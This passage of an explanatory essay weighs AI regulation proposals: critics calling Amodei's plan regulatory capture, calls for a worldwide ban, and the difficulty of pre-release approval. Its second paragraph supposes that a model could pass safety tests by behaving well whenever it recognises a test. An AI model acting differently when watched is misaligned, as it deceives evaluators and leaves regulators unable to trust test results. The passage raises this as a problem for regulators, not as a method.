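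None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company might well welcome expensive tests that its smaller rivals can't afford. That would be a reason to design the tests differently, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, would presumably object that the plan allows far too much.

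Narayanan and Kapoor's principle counts most strongly against requiring approval before release, because a regulator would have to justify each refusal without a reliable estimate of the risk. Requiring approval also raises Yampolskiy's pit bull problem. No advanced model would pass if the regulator demanded proof of safety, but if it asked only for good behaviour in tests, a model could easily pass by behaving well whenever it recognised one. The regulator would have to choose a standard between these two, which would require at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is.
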